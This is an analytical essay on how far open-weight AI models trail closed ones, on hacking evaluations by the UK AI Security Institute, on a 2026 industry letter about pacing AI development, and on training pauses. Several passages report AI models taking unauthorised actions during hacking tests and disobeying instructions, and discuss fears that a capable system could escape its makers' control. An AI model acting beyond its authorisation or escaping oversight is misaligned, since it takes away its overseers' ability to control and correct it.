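In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the leading model by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines results from many standard tests. For each day, they counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day.

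The four-month figure favors the open models because it counts one as having caught up when its score is within the margin of error of the older closed model's. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was also about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Edwards and Emberson give two more reasons the lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests, and companies do not always release their most capable closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate test of reasoning about furniture assembly, on which the open models were about seven months behind.

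The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

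AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how GLM-5.2 would perform against a well-protected company. They also don't show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose hacking ability had jumped sharply. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that catching up may take longer. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, set a record for open models but trailed the leading American ones by a wide margin at attacking software. The article suggests that distillation, or training one model to imitate another, may be a reason. That would make sense if imitation passes on common skills better than rare ones.

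Neither lag measures how well anyone is containing AI. Companies keep their weights closed partly to make money, and open developers may be behind because they have fewer chips. The lags also don't measure the gap between the United States and China. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, but Alibaba, for example, offers some of its models only through its own service.

The lags are still useful because the number of holders rises abruptly when they end. The company behind a closed model can monitor its users, block some of them or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

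### Companies and governments that held back

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later passed 1,300. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

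The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Similarly, the 1899 Hague conference expressed only a wish that governments would study limits on new rifles, and nothing came of it. But the people who signed the 2026 letter build the technology themselves, and they have a plausible reason for not stopping. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone.

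AI companies have paused training for short periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026 after their models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests, but that both were still working on more powerful models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training. In September OpenAI paused training again, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Both companies meant to carry on, so these pauses were closer to a temporary halt for repairs than to giving up the technology.

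The US government has also delayed models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. This shows that a strong enforcer can delay companies on its own territory. But the government has been reluctant to go further, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation that autumn, arguing that it would hurt growth and competition.

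A lasting limit on American companies would probably also need China's agreement. In September 2026, Axios reported that the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology. The agreement did not limit what either side could build, but the dialogue could still help if it gave each government a way to check the other's claims.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

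Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide, but running a trained model can be very cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model. Chip controls can therefore do much more to limit who trains the best models than who uses them. Every additional nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs more uranium or plutonium.

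A ban also does more harm when a technology has civilian uses. Tokugawa officials let villagers keep guns because wild boar ate their crops, and AI has far more peaceful users than the matchlock did. Even the November rule on rented computing power exempts the systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media. Exemptions like this are reasonable, but they give buyers a plausible way to disguise a prohibited use, much as hunting rifles did under the arms convention of 1919.

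Another difference could make restraint easier. Greek fire could burn a careless crew, but it could not act against the emperor on its own. Many AI researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape its makers' control, and the unauthorised actions of 2026 made this fear harder to dismiss. A government that shared the fear would have a selfish reason to hold back, even if its rival went ahead.

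Suppose two governments can each run an AI project with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The risk is 10 per cent if only one goes ahead and, if the risks are independent, 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, if both do. By joining its rival, the second government adds nine percentage points of risk but avoids falling behind, so it should hold back only if the disaster would be more than about 11 times as bad as falling behind. If each project's chance of causing a disaster is 1 per cent, the disaster would have to be about 100 times as bad.

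The danger that artificial intelligence poses to its holder makes restraint more likely only if leaders believe in that danger, and experts disagree widely about how likely a disaster is.

### What a few months could be used for

AISI values the lag between closed and open models mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. A software company with access to the best closed model can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own products before an open model lets anyone look for them. Each new closed model starts another period of preparation. A few months are enough to repair many flaws in a widely used program, but a hospital or power company with old equipment may need years.

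The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want the option of a longer delay, saying that society may need to "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" (quoted in Reece 2026). Developers could use the delay to test a model more thoroughly before releasing it, or to find out why it had disobeyed instructions. The delay would improve safety much less if the leading companies spent it training an even more powerful model.

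Governments are unlikely to write new laws in a few months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the law did not enter into force until August 2024. A short delay would be much more useful to governments that had already drafted their rules and trained inspectors.
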